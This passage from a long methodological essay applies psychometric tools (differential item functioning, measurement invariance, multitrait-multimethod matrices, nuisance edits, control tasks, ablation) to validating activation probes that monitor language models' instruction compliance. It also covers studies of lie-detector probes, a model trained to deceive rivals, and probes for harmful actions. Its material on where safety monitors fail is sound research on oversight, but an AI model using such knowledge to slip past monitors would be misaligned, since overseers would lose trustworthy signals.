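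The usual solution is to choose an anchor, an item that researchers assume works the same way in every group, and set its δ to zero. Wallin and Huang give an example in which this assumption is wrong. Five equally discriminating items have true shifts of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If researchers choose the fifth as the anchor, the model fits exactly as well as it does with the true shifts, but the estimated shifts become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. The three sound items then look faulty, the worst item looks sound, and the group's estimated average trait level is 0.8 too high.

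Zheng (2026), in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, faced this problem with a four-item questionnaire that infers authoritarianism from the qualities people value in children. Black Americans score higher on it than white Americans. Allowing for items that worked differently in the two groups reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it. That conclusion depends on at least one item working the same way in both groups. With only four items, a mistake about one has a large effect, and a study with four or six probes has the same weakness.

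When nobody knows which items are sound, one option is to choose the c that minimizes the sum of the absolute shifts. If the items discriminate equally, the best c is the median shift. In Wallin and Huang's example the median is 0, which is correct. But the method works there only because most of the items are sound, and that is risky to assume for probes that all read the same activations. If word-limit responses are longer and five of six probes respond to length, the median shift reflects length, and the only sound probe looks faulty.

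### DIF for a probe with a cut-off

The verifier's verdict isn't computed from the activations, so researchers can use it as an anchor to test for differential item functioning (DIF). They match responses on the verdict, then compare the probe's scores across constraint types. Most DIF methods are for items marked right or wrong, so the test uses only whether each score is above the alarm's cut-off.

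With 1,000 responses in each cell and a cut-off of 1, the shifted probe should give these counts on average:

| Verdict | Type A above the cut-off | Type A below | Type B above | Type B below | Odds ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violated | 158.7 | 841.3 | 841.3 | 158.7 | 28 |
| Complied | 841.3 | 158.7 | 998.65 | 1.35 | 140 |

The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the rows into one odds ratio. With type A as the reference group, it is

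α = Σ (A above × B below / n) / Σ (A below × B above / n)

where n is the number of responses in a row, here 2,000 in both. This gives an α of 0.030, meaning that at the same verdict, the odds of scoring above the cut-off are about 33 times higher in type B. By convention, researchers report −2.35 ln α, which is 0 when there is no DIF and positive when the items favour the second group. For the shifted probe it is 8.2.

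*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) gives the usual limits for differential item functioning (DIF), which is negligible if the absolute value is below 1, moderate from 1 to 1.5, and large at 1.5 or more. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) counts DIF as large only if the value is also significantly greater than 1. The standard error here is about 0.3 if the responses are independent, so 8.2 easily meets both conditions.

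These limits come from educational testing, but they are reasonable for an alarm. If the types differed by 0.35 points instead of 2, the statistic would be about 1.5, and the alarm would miss 16% of violations in one type and 26% in the other. Most people running a monitor would want to know about that difference.

Logistic regression can also show whether the DIF is uniform, meaning that the odds ratio is the same at every level of compliance. With P as the chance of a score above the cut-off, y = 1 for a pass from the verifier, and g = 1 for type B, the model is

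ln[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁y + β₂g + β₃yg

If β₃ is 0, β₂ measures uniform DIF; otherwise, the DIF is non-uniform. For the shifted probe, β₂ is 3.3 and β₃ is 1.6, which suggests that the probe favours type B more strongly among compliant responses.

But the probe adds the same 2 points to violations and compliant responses. The DIF only looks non-uniform because of where the cut-off falls in the tails of the score distributions. Moving the cut-off from 1 to 2 makes both odds ratios 43 and β₃ zero. Replacing the left side of the model with Φ⁻¹(P) also removes the interaction at any cut-off, because the scores are normally distributed. It's therefore worth repeating the analysis on the scores themselves, using the regression x = a_g + b_g·y. Different intercepts with equal slopes indicate uniform DIF, and different slopes indicate non-uniform DIF.

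### Measuring how large the DIF is

The many other measures of DIF don't always agree. Cichrová and colleagues tested several of them in 1,008 simulated settings with 1,000 datasets each. One popular measure is the increase in R², the share of variation explained, when the logistic model includes the group. With its usual limits of 0.035 and 0.07, it put only 27% of items with uniform DIF in the right class. Lowering the limits to 0.01 and 0.021 raised this to 63%, about the same as the other good measures. For non-uniform DIF, the best result was about 46%.

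They also applied the measures to a survey of 180,553 adolescents. Among respondents with the same average level of health complaints, about 70% of 11-year-olds and 83% of 15-year-olds reported trouble sleeping. This difference was classed as negligible, moderate or large, depending on the measure. The new limits changed the class for some measures, but the classes still ranged from negligible to large, and several values were close to a boundary.

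For a monitor, the error rates at the actual cut-off are more useful than a label of invariant or non-invariant. Lai and Zhang (2021) note that surprisingly little research has examined how non-invariance affects the accuracy of classification decisions, even though people often use tests to make them. They build on a framework by Millsap and Kwok for studying this effect. The shifted probe raises false alarms on 16% of compliant responses in type A and 0.1% in type B, so someone who checked only false alarms would think it worked better on type B. However, it misses 16% of violations in type A and 84% in type B.

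### Many types and many probes

Five constraint types form ten pairs, so testing six probes on every pair takes 60 tests. Even without any DIF, about three would be significant at the 5% level. Researchers can instead start with six tests, one per probe, for any difference among the five types, and then compare pairs only for the probes that show a difference.

Researchers also must choose which kind of error to control. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. To keep this rate at 5% across 60 tests, researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05k/60, and flag the first k. A stricter approach limits the chance of any false flag. To do this, researchers simulate many datasets without DIF, record the largest test statistic in each, and flag only results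 above the 95th percentile of those maxima.

For probes, the simulation should account for wording. The standard error of 0.3 above assumes that responses are independent, but all responses to one wording share its effect on the score. If wording effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the difference between two types with 20 wordings each has a standard error of at least 0.16 points. A shift of 0.35 points, which counts as large, is only about two standard errors from zero.

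One way to handle this is to randomly reassign whole wordings to the types, keeping each response with its wording and verdict, and recalculate all 60 statistics. Repeating this several thousand times shows how large the biggest statistic gets when type makes no difference. This method preserves both wording effects and the correlations between probes, but it assumes that, apart from DIF, wordings of different types are interchangeable once the verdict is known.

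With many types, a single reference type is a poor choice because an unusual reference makes every other type appear to have DIF. Researchers can instead measure each type's shift from the average of all types. Wallin and Huang also describe models that treat the shifts as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation ω. For a monitor, ω may be the most useful number because it indicates how far off an untested type's scores are likely to be. But five types give only a rough estimate of ω. Even if every shift were known exactly, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

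### The problem of matching

All of these tests assume that responses with the same verdict are equally compliant, but the verdict is only a coarse measure of compliance. If one constraint type has worse violations or narrower passes than another, a probe that works perfectly can appear to have DIF.

Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, proved this for tests that select people. They assume that a continuous ability determines who is suitable and that the test measures it the same way in two groups. If one group has a higher average ability but the same spread, the test accepts a larger share of both its suitable and its unsuitable members. This happens because, on average, its suitable members are further above the ability cutoff for suitability and its unsuitable members are closer to it. Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement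 Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, correct some errors in the original for groups with unequal spread and extend the result to many non-normal distributions.

For a probe, suppose compliance η has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two types. The verifier passes responses with η above 0. The probe's score is η plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is 0. The probe is fully invariant, but the DIF test gives these results:

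| Compliance rates of the two types | Compliant responses above the cut-off | Violations above the cut-off | −2.35 ln α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% and 16% | 84% and 68% | 32% and 16% | 2.2 |
| 70% and 30% | 80% and 71% | 29% and 20% | 1.1 |
| 60% and 40% | 77% and 73% | 27% and 23% | 0.5 |

At compliance rates of 84% and 16%, the test shows large DIF in a probe that has none. The five-type design allows rates between 30% and 70%, which could still produce moderate false DIF. Giving every type a similar rate would mostly fix this, but only if the types also have the same spread of compliance.

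Equal rates don't help if failures are near misses in one type and complete failures in another. In the earlier example, the average η was 0.4 for word-limit failures and −1 for keyword failures. With a loading of 1, a standard deviation of 1 around these averages and a cut-off of 0, 66% of word-limit failures and 16% of keyword failures score above the cut-off. Among the failures alone, −2.35 ln α is 5.4, even though equally compliant responses are equally likely to score above the cut-off in both types.

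Matching responses by degree of compliance instead of by verdict would solve this, but it requires a scale that applies across constraint types. There is no obvious scale, just as there was none for comparing the 399-word post with the reply missing one keyword.

### How benchmark studies have dealt with matching

Comparing benchmarks across languages raises a similar problem. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 language models on translated versions of two benchmarks, one of grade-school mathematics and one of general knowledge. In their study, the items are questions, the groups are languages, and the same models take the test in each language. They write in an appendix that classical DIF requires matching groups on ability, which is "ill-defined" in this setting because the language itself affects how well models perform.

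They nevertheless run a DIF test. For each language, they use the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages as anchors to put that language's question difficulties on the same scale as the English ones. They then check whether each remaining question became harder or easier relative to the anchors, with a false discovery rate of 5%. On average, 48.3% of the mathematics questions and 31.8% of the general-knowledge questions showed DIF. The highest rate on general knowledge was 69%, for Swahili.

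The appendix and the test are compatible if the results describe only relative changes. If translation into Swahili makes every question harder by the same amount, the anchors get harder too, and the change shows up in the test as lower model ability in Swahili. The test can identify questions that changed more than others, but it can't show whether the benchmark as a whole measures the same ability in both languages. Dhar and colleagues also chose the anchors using the same answers they tested. Wallin and Huang warn that ordinary significance tests don't account for this kind of selection, so the exact percentages are less certain than they look.

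Probes have a harder version of the same problem. A mathematics question has the same correct answer in English and Swahili, so a correct answer at least means the same thing in both. It is less clear that meeting a word limit means the same thing as meeting a tone request.

A safety benchmark shows how much the choice of matching variable can matter. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 81 models on 398 prompts from HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to get models to produce harmful or copyrighted material. It compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, matching them on overall refusal score, divided into three bands. To limit the chance of any false flag, it set the threshold for flagging a prompt using the largest statistics from 5,000 simulated datasets without DIF. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 prompts.

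They then matched models separately for direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, and only one flag remained. A factor analysis had already shown that a single refusal score doesn't explain the responses well, and that copyright prompts stand apart from the rest. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing copyrighted text depends mostly on what a model has memorised. Two models with the same overall score could therefore differ in how willing they are to refuse and how much text they have memorised, and that difference would look like DIF in individual prompts.

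This explanation is plausible, but the drop from 13 flags to one doesn't prove it. Each separate score is calculated from the same prompts that the test examines. If the copyright prompts as a group really do work differently for one developer's models, the copyright score includes that difference and the flags disappear. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this, and that models from one developer are not independent. For probes, matching within ever narrower categories of compliance could likewise remove the difference between types that the study is meant to detect.

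Their comparison of closed and open models also shows that a difference in averages is not evidence of DIF. The closed models averaged much higher (0.776 against 0.507), but the test flagged no prompts once it matched models on refusal ability.

An item can show DIF without being flawed. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the text of about 42,000 school test questions. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to topics the test was supposed to cover. If boys and girls with the same overall mathematics score differ on geometry, geometry questions will show DIF, but removing them would make the test worse. Similarly, if researchers decide that compliance with a tone request includes politeness, a probe that responds to politeness may show DIF for a legitimate reason. Researchers should decide what counts as compliance before they see which probes show DIF.

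No matching method solves the problem for every constraint, but researchers can reduce it. They can compare only clear cases, such as replies with all the keywords and replies with none, although this leaves near misses untested. They can also ask people to rate how badly each response fails the person who made the request. This provides a common scale, but the result then depends on the raters' judgement. Wallin and Huang recommend repeating the analysis under several reasonable assumptions. If a probe gives higher scores for word limits than for other constraints whether researchers match on the verdict, on clear cases or on ratings, the difference is unlikely to come from the matching.

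### When the same score means a different chance of compliance

People who use a monitor usually start from the score and want to know about the compliance, whereas measurement invariance starts from the compliance. The two directions can give different answers. Suppose a probe works identically in every type, with 84% of compliant responses and 16% of violations above the cut-off. If a share p of responses comply, the chance that a response above the cut-off complies is

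0.84p / [0.84p + 0.16(1 − p)]

This chance depends heavily on the base rate p, as does the chance that a response below the cut-off is a violation.

| Base rate of compliance | Compliant responses among those above the cut-off | Violations among those below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 37% |
| 50% | 84% | 84% |
| 10% | 37% | 98% |

For a constraint type that the model usually follows, nearly two-thirds of the alarms are false, even though the probe has not changed and a DIF test would not flag it.

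Prediction invariance means that equal scores imply the same expected outcome in every group, such as the same chance of compliance. For decades, many psychologists treated it as the definition of an unbiased test. Borsboom and colleagues cite results by the psychometrician Roger Millsap showing that when groups differ on the trait, a test can't have both prediction invariance and measurement invariance, except in some unusual cases.

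The shifted probe shows the conflict exactly. Suppose the model complies with 12% of type A prompts and 88% of type B prompts, so that the log-odds of compliance are −2 and 2. For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1 and averages 2 points apart, each point of score adds 2 to the log-odds, measured from the midpoint between the averages. The log-odds of compliance at score x are therefore

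- type A: −2 + 2(x − 1) = 2x − 4
- type B: 2 + 2(x − 3) = 2x − 4

Each score corresponds to the same chance of compliance in both types, so prediction invariance holds. Measurement invariance fails badly because equally compliant responses score 2 points higher in type B.

A pooled probe may acquire such a shift from its training. Logistic regression is fitted to give accurate probabilities. If compliance rates differ between types in the training data, and the activations encode the type, the best available probe gives higher scores to the types that the model usually follows. We should then expect scalar invariance to fail. Balancing compliant and violating responses within each type removes this source of the shift, but balancing only the totals does not.

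Borsboom and colleagues argue that measurement invariance defines an unbiased test better than prediction does. Under a definition based on prediction, a test could count as unbiased even if equally able people from different groups had different expected scores. They also object that prediction depends on which outcome researchers choose and when they measure it. This second objection applies less to recognition probes, since the verdict concerns the same response that the probe reads. For a forecast probe, the goal may be a well-calibrated probability, in which case the compliance rate of the constraint type is useful information.

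There is a similar difficulty with degrees of compliance. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that two people with the same test score can have different expected trait levels even when scalar invariance holds. If the test is equally reliable in both groups, the difference is

κ(1 − ω)

where κ is the difference between the groups' average trait levels and ω is the share of the score's variance that comes from the trait. In the example of the invariant probe with compliance rates of 84% and 16%, κ is 2 and ω is 0.5. Two responses with the same score then differ by a full unit in expected compliance. If ω also differs between groups, the gap depends on the score, and it can change direction.

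More reliable scores reduce the gap. Averaging six such probes would raise ω to 0.86 and cut the gap to 0.29, provided their errors were independent. If half of each probe's error variance came from a nuisance variable they all shared, such as length, ω would reach only 0.63 and the gap would still be 0.74.

Relying on base rates is also risky for a monitor because they can change. Suppose the shifted probe is in use with compliance rates of 12% and 88%, where a score of 2 means a 50% chance of compliance in both types. A model update then reduces compliance with type B from 88% to 50%, but the average scores for compliant and violating responses stay the same. A score of 2 in type B now means only a 12% chance of compliance, so anyone still reading it as 50% would overestimate compliance.

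## Checking that the shared signal is compliance

A set of probes can pass every test of invariance without measuring compliance. Suppose six probes respond only to fluency, and in every constraint type compliant responses score one standard deviation higher than violations because they are more fluent. A single factor, fluency, then explains the covariances, and the loadings and intercepts are equal across types. Responses with the same verdict have the same scores in every type, so a DIF test finds no difference between types. Each probe also has an AUROC of 0.76 within every type.

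Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof that accuracy can't expose this kind of fault. Let T be 1 for a compliant response and 0 for a violation, and let N be 1 if the response has some nuisance attribute, such as being long. Compare the scores

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

Under s₂, every compliant response scores at least 1 and every violation scores at most α. Both scores thus rank every compliant response above every violation, which gives them an AUROC of 1, but only s₂ changes when a response gets longer. If α is the same for every constraint type and long responses are equally common at each level of compliance, s₂ is also invariant.

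With noisy scores, the contaminated probe can even look better. Suppose α is 0.6, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the nuisance agrees with compliance in 90% of both compliant and violating responses. The AUROC is then 0.92 for s₁ and 0.97 for s₂, so choosing the probe with the higher AUROC selects the contaminated one. On responses where compliance and the nuisance disagree, such as short compliant responses and long violations, s₁ still has an AUROC of 0.92, but s₂ has only 0.71.

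### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists look for two kinds of evidence about what a score measures. Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure doesn't simply follow some other construct. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined the two in the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which lists the correlations among several constructs (traits), each measured by several methods.

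For compliance probes, sensible competitors are truthfulness, difficulty and refusal. One method could be a linear probe for each, and the other a rating from 0 to 10 by a separate language model that reads only the text. Suppose a study finds these correlations among responses to one constraint type:

| | Rated compliance | Rated truthfulness | Rated difficulty | Rated refusal | Truthfulness probe | Difficulty probe | Refusal probe |
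|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance probe | **0.48** | 0.14 | −0.17 | −0.22 | 0.56 | −0.49 | −0.22 |
| Truthfulness probe | 0.19 | **0.64** | −0.17 | 0.00 | – | −0.41 | 0.00 |
| Difficulty probe | −0.26 | −0.19 | **0.56** | 0.14 | | – | 0.14 |
| Refusal probe | −0.29 | 0.00 | 0.13 | **0.81** | | | – |

The bold figures are correlations between two measures of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske required these to be clearly above zero, larger than correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, and larger than those between measures that share only a method. The last comparison also needs the six correlations among the ratings, which the table omits. Only the absolute values of the correlations matter here.

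The compliance probe meets the first two requirements but fails the third, while the other three probes pass. The compliance probe correlates with rated compliance at 0.48, but with the truthfulness probe at 0.56 and the difficulty probe at −0.49. The ratings of these traits are much more weakly correlated, so the probes probably share some other signal in the activations, such as fluency.

The third requirement is often the hardest to meet. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied all three to measures of personality facets in language models that simulate users. Of 360 tests, 99% met the first requirement, 79% the second and 71% the third, and 68% met all three. Measures of the same facet correlated at 0.73 on average, so a study that checked only for agreement would have accepted nearly all of them.

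A general factor can also inflate every correlation. *EviDial* (2026) covers judgements about nine symptoms of depression. Its measures of the same symptom by different methods correlated at 0.74, and its measures of different symptoms by the same method correlated at 0.31. Subtracting each participant's mean lowered these correlations to 0.62 and −0.07. The same correction would be misleading with four probes, because subtracting the mean from four unrelated scores with equal variances makes them correlate at −0.33.

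The two methods must differ substantially, so probes at neighbouring layers don't count as two methods. Researchers should also compute the matrix within each constraint type.

### Equally accurate probes, different mixtures

Correlations alone can't show which trait a probe measures when two traits tend to occur together. Compliant responses may well be more truthful on average, in which case a good compliance probe would also correlate with truthfulness. A stricter check is to vary a nuisance trait, such as truthfulness, while holding compliance fixed, and see whether the score changes.

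Klein ran this check on probes for other concepts, using four tasks and two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One task used restaurant reviews, with sentiment about the service as the target and sentiment about the food as the nuisance. Another used biographies, with surgeon or nurse as the target and gender as the nuisance. The other two used Amazon reviews, with negative sentiment as the target and either negation or first-person wording as the nuisance. In each task, Klein fitted 70 standard probes, which varied in layer, fitting method and settings. Klein also fitted 35 "erased" probes after projecting out directions associated with the nuisance.

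Klein measured nuisance sensitivity by editing texts to flip the nuisance while keeping the target, then dividing the average change in score by the average score gap between the target's two classes. A value of 0.5 means the edit moves the score half as far as a change in the target would. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B when target and nuisance agreed in 90% of the training cases.

| Target and nuisance | Range among standard probes equivalent to the most accurate | Probe with the highest AUROC | Standard probe chosen on conflict cases | Probe chosen on conflict cases, erased probes included |
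|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food sentiment | 0.54–0.83 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Negative sentiment and negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Negative sentiment and first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

All the probes included in the ranges had AUROCs within 0.01 of the best, yet rewriting a review's comments about the food moved one probe's "service" score 83% of the way to the other class. Accuracy did not reliably predict this nuisance sensitivity, since their rank correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Convergent evidence didn't reveal the problem either, because every leading probe in the restaurant setting responded fully to edits about the service, regardless of how it responded to edits about the food.

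The training data explain most of this. When Klein balanced them so that the nuisance did not predict the target, the average effect of nuisance edits nearly vanished in three settings and shrank in the restaurant one. Nuisance edits still shifted individual restaurant reviews by a median of 0.25 in Qwen2.5-7B, but the rises and falls largely cancelled out. Because a low average can hide large errors on single cases, a study should also report the average absolute change.

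First-person wording has almost no relation to sentiment in natural reviews (66% of negative and 68% of positive reviews use it), while negation is twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. Yet when both features were equally correlated with sentiment in the training data, probes picked up first-person wording at least as much as negation. An accidental correlation in a small compliance dataset could therefore distort a probe as much as one that holds everywhere, so both kinds belong on a list of nuisances.

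In Klein's conflict cases, the target and the nuisance disagree. Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC on these cases reduced nuisance sensitivity wherever the usual choice was sensitive, and lowered ordinary AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. This requires nuisance labels but no edited texts. A high AUROC on conflict cases doesn't prove that a probe is valid, because a score that measures only the reverse of the nuisance also ranks them perfectly. The choice should therefore be limited to probes that are also accurate on ordinary cases.

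### Editing only the nuisance in a compliance study

The same procedure suits compliance probes, and the edits are easier to check. Klein needed two language models to judge whether an edit had left the target unchanged, and they jointly accepted only 41% of the restaurant edits. For keywords or commas, a program can check this exactly.

Researchers should name the nuisances before training. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, recommend listing nuisances such as topic, style and length alongside the definition of the construct, and collecting clear high, low and borderline examples. For compliance, prompt wording belongs on the list because the direction found by Heo and colleagues aligned most closely with rewording. Some possible edits are:

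| Nuisance | Edit | Constraint types where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Add a sentence with no required word or comma | Word limits |
| Fluency | Introduce an awkward phrase | Formal tone |
| Truth | Change "adults need seven hours of sleep" to "three hours" | None of the five |
| Prompt wording | Replace "at most 50 words" with "under 51 words" | None of the five |

The third column matters because a nuisance variable for one constraint can be part of another. For example, a word limit is a constraint on length, which is irrelevant to a keyword rule. No study can therefore show that a probe ignores length in every type, and a pooled probe may have learned to use length from a type where it is relevant and then applied it to the others.

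Each nuisance edit needs a placebo edit, a change of similar size that alters neither compliance nor the nuisance, such as swapping neutral words for synonyms. For example, compliant responses to a keyword rule might score 2 points above violations. If added sentences raise the score by 0.6 and placebo edits raise it by 0.1, dividing by the 2-point gap gives sensitivities of 0.30 and 0.05, so length affects the score beyond the effect of editing alone. Repeating the calculation for each constraint type shows whether the contamination is the same across types. If it is, the invariance tests probably missed it.

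Forecast probes need an extra step, because rewording a prompt can change how often the model complies. Researchers can sample 20 or so responses to each version and keep the pairs with similar compliance rates, although 20 responses are too few to detect small differences.

Editing text can introduce errors. Two other language models rated 12% to 22% of a sample of Klein's accepted negation edits as wrong, mostly where the edit had added a negation. A study can avoid editing by crossing the attributes from the start. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) did this for probes that test whether a model recognises it is being tested. It crossed benchmark-style format with the purpose of the prompt in a two-by-two design, matched the lengths, and concluded that without such controls probe accuracy may reflect format.

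### When truth and compliance come apart

The clearest evidence that compliance gets mixed up with another construct comes from work on lie detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests eight published probes that detect whether a model's answer is truthful, plus a chat version of one of them. In one dataset, every true answer breaks an instruction. For example, the system prompt requires a single integer in square brackets, the user asks for 7 + 6, and the probe has to score "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]".

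On Llama 3.3 70B, eight of the nine probes had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, so they mostly ranked the false answers as more truthful. The ninth scored 0.96, but it had scored 0.20 on ordinary role-play data, where it mostly ranked answers backwards. Seven of the nine probes scored below 0.5 on Gemma 3 27B, and four did on Gemma 4 31B.

Because truth and compliance are exact opposites in this dataset, an AUROC of 0.07 for truth is an AUROC of 0.93 for compliance. Several lie detectors would therefore have passed as good compliance probes, at least for this one formatting rule. Presumably, a compliance probe may also learn correctness instead of compliance if the compliant responses in its training data are mostly correct and the violations are mostly muddled.

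At least one of the lie detectors was probably not just measuring how probable each answer was. The chat version of the probe scored 0.105 on the compliance test, but it ranked answers perfectly on another dataset in which the false answer was always the more probable one.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* calls complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing". In the paper's game, a model should tell an ally the value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. On ally trials, the true value and the prescribed answer are the same, so those trials alone cannot show which one a probe has learned. In a Gemma-2-9B model trained to play the game, a probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. They also had about twice as many training cases, but adding more ally trials could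 not have separated the two labels.

von Klinski and colleagues repaired their own probe in a similar way. They added yes-or-no questions with a system prompt that demanded the wrong answer, and labelled both possible answers by whether they were factually correct. The AUROC on the compliance test rose from 0.105 to 1.000. The improvement carried over to a harder test, where true and false answers both followed a system prompt such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist". There the new probe scored 0.976, compared with 0.885 for the version without the added questions.

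A compliance probe needs the corresponding fix, with labels that record whether the response followed the instruction. In the arithmetic example, the training set would contain "[13]", "(13)", "[11]" and "(11)" in equal numbers, with the two answers in square brackets labelled compliant. Researchers should then report the AUROC on "(13)" and "[11]" separately, since these are the conflict cases.

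A probe can pass every confounder test and still fail for a reason the tests don't cover. On Gemma 4, one published lie detector scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests, which covered compliance, probability and the beliefs of a role-played character, but it scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt.

### Reading the situation or the coming action

A forecast probe may also be detecting the situation described in the prompt rather than whether the model will comply. Fomin, David and LeVi (2026), in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, looked for signals that a model was about to do something harmful. They took activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of an unsafe passage they had placed at the start of its response. Probes identified the domain of the prompt with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for what the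 model did next reached an AUC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points above always guessing the more common outcome.

Part of that 0.801 may come from detecting the domain, just as a compliance probe can score higher by detecting the constraint type. The transfer results are consistent with this. When Fomin and colleagues trained on one domain and tested on another, five of the six combinations showed no gain.

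They also tested a direction that separated a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from its base model with an AUC of 1.000. It was useless as an alarm because its score never crossed the threshold in any of the 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe passage. The contrast was perfect by construction, so the AUC showed only that the two sets of activations differed.

No probe can make a forecast that depends on text the model has not yet read. In another test, two prompts were identical up to a point, and their activations before that point didn't differ.

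### Control tasks with random labels

A probe can also succeed because it has enough weights to learn almost anything. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by comparing probes trained to label words by part of speech with the same kinds of probe trained on a control task. There, each distinct word had a fixed label drawn at random, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus accuracy on the control task.

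| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The network was 0.1 points more accurate but could also memorise much more. So if a network beats a linear compliance probe by a few points, that is weak evidence of a nonlinear compliance signal unless the network also beats its own control.

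The way researchers randomise the labels determines what the control rules out. The earlier score that depends only on the constraint type has an AUROC of 0.90. If researchers shuffle the labels across all cases, the control probe's AUROC falls to 0.50, and the score appears to have a selectivity of 0.40. If they shuffle only within each type, each type keeps its compliance rate, so the control probe can also reach 0.90, and selectivity is zero.

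*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this second kind of shuffle to check whether its probes were only inferring a state's position and predicting the success rate at that position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled version, by 0.284 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Compliance studies could use the same method, replacing position with constraint type, or with type and wording together.

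*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the original control task rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the task's random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model, so the task measures the activations as well as the probe.

A more serious limit for compliance is that a probe can be highly selective while tracking a nuisance variable. If long responses usually comply, a length probe will predict the real labels well and shuffled labels badly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property, but a length probe would meet that standard without measuring compliance. Control tasks rule out memorisation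 and, with the right shuffle, constraint type, but they don't rule out length or fluency.

### What interventions on a direction add

Successful steering along a direction doesn't show what that direction measures, and the direction that measures a property best may not be the best one for steering. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compares steering along two directions in a model told to deceive rivals. As the strength of the push varied, the rate of truthful answers on trials where the bit was 1 ranged from 0.365 to 0.524 for the direction that read the truth correctly, and from 0.161 to 0.929 for the direction that had learned the ambiguous label.

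Removing a direction instead tests whether the model needs it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, tried both adding and removing a direction that separated good from bad outcomes in a text maze. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding it changed 3.8% of actions, while random directions of the same size each changed at most 1%. Removing it barely changed the difference between the model's actions after good and bad news (from 0.313 to 0.303).

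Removing one direction rarely removes the information, so unchanged performance doesn't show that the model doesn't use it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example in which a model stores the same value y in two activations, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Deleting that activation leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second equally well. The model's performance collapses if it relies on the first copy, even though y is still present, but doesn't change if it relies on the second, even though the model depends on y.

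Jiang found the same thing in small trained models, where refitted probes recovered their original accuracy after a single direction was removed. A proper necessity check therefore removes directions repeatedly until no linear probe beats chance, as Rocchetti and Ferrara did. It then measures the damage to the model's behaviour rather than to other probes. It also removes an equal number of random directions for comparison, since removing enough directions of any kind will break a model.

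The corrected check reversed the conclusion on two artificial tasks, tracking whether a string has an odd number of ones and composing permutations. Deleting a single direction had removed at most 4.9% of the models' advantage over guessing. Deleting the whole set removed between 78% and 98% of it in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random sets removed at most 4%. These models had only four layers. In pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, removal was usually incomplete even after 256 directions were deleted, so the check may be hard to carry out on the 8-billion-parameter models common in compliance research.

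To learn whether a model uses a compliance signal, researchers would need to remove the signal, let the model write responses, and check them with the verifier. They should also check that the model can still write fluent text and answer ordinary questions, because a model that has lost those abilities will break most constraints anyway.

Whether a compliance probe has to pass this check depends on what it is claimed to measure. A commitment probe is supposed to read the model's decision, so removing the signal should change which instruction the model follows. A recognition probe reads a finished response, when the model may have no further use for information about compliance, so the probe could measure compliance accurately and still fail every necessity test.

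## What a failed transfer shows and does not show

Suppose a keyword probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on new keyword prompts and 0.52 on requests for a formal tone. One explanation is that the model has no common signal for the two kinds of compliance. But a transfer test can also fail for other reasons:

- The test has too few cases.
- The signal for tone is at a different layer or token position.
- The scores have a different intercept on tone requests, so the ordering transfers but the cut-off does not.
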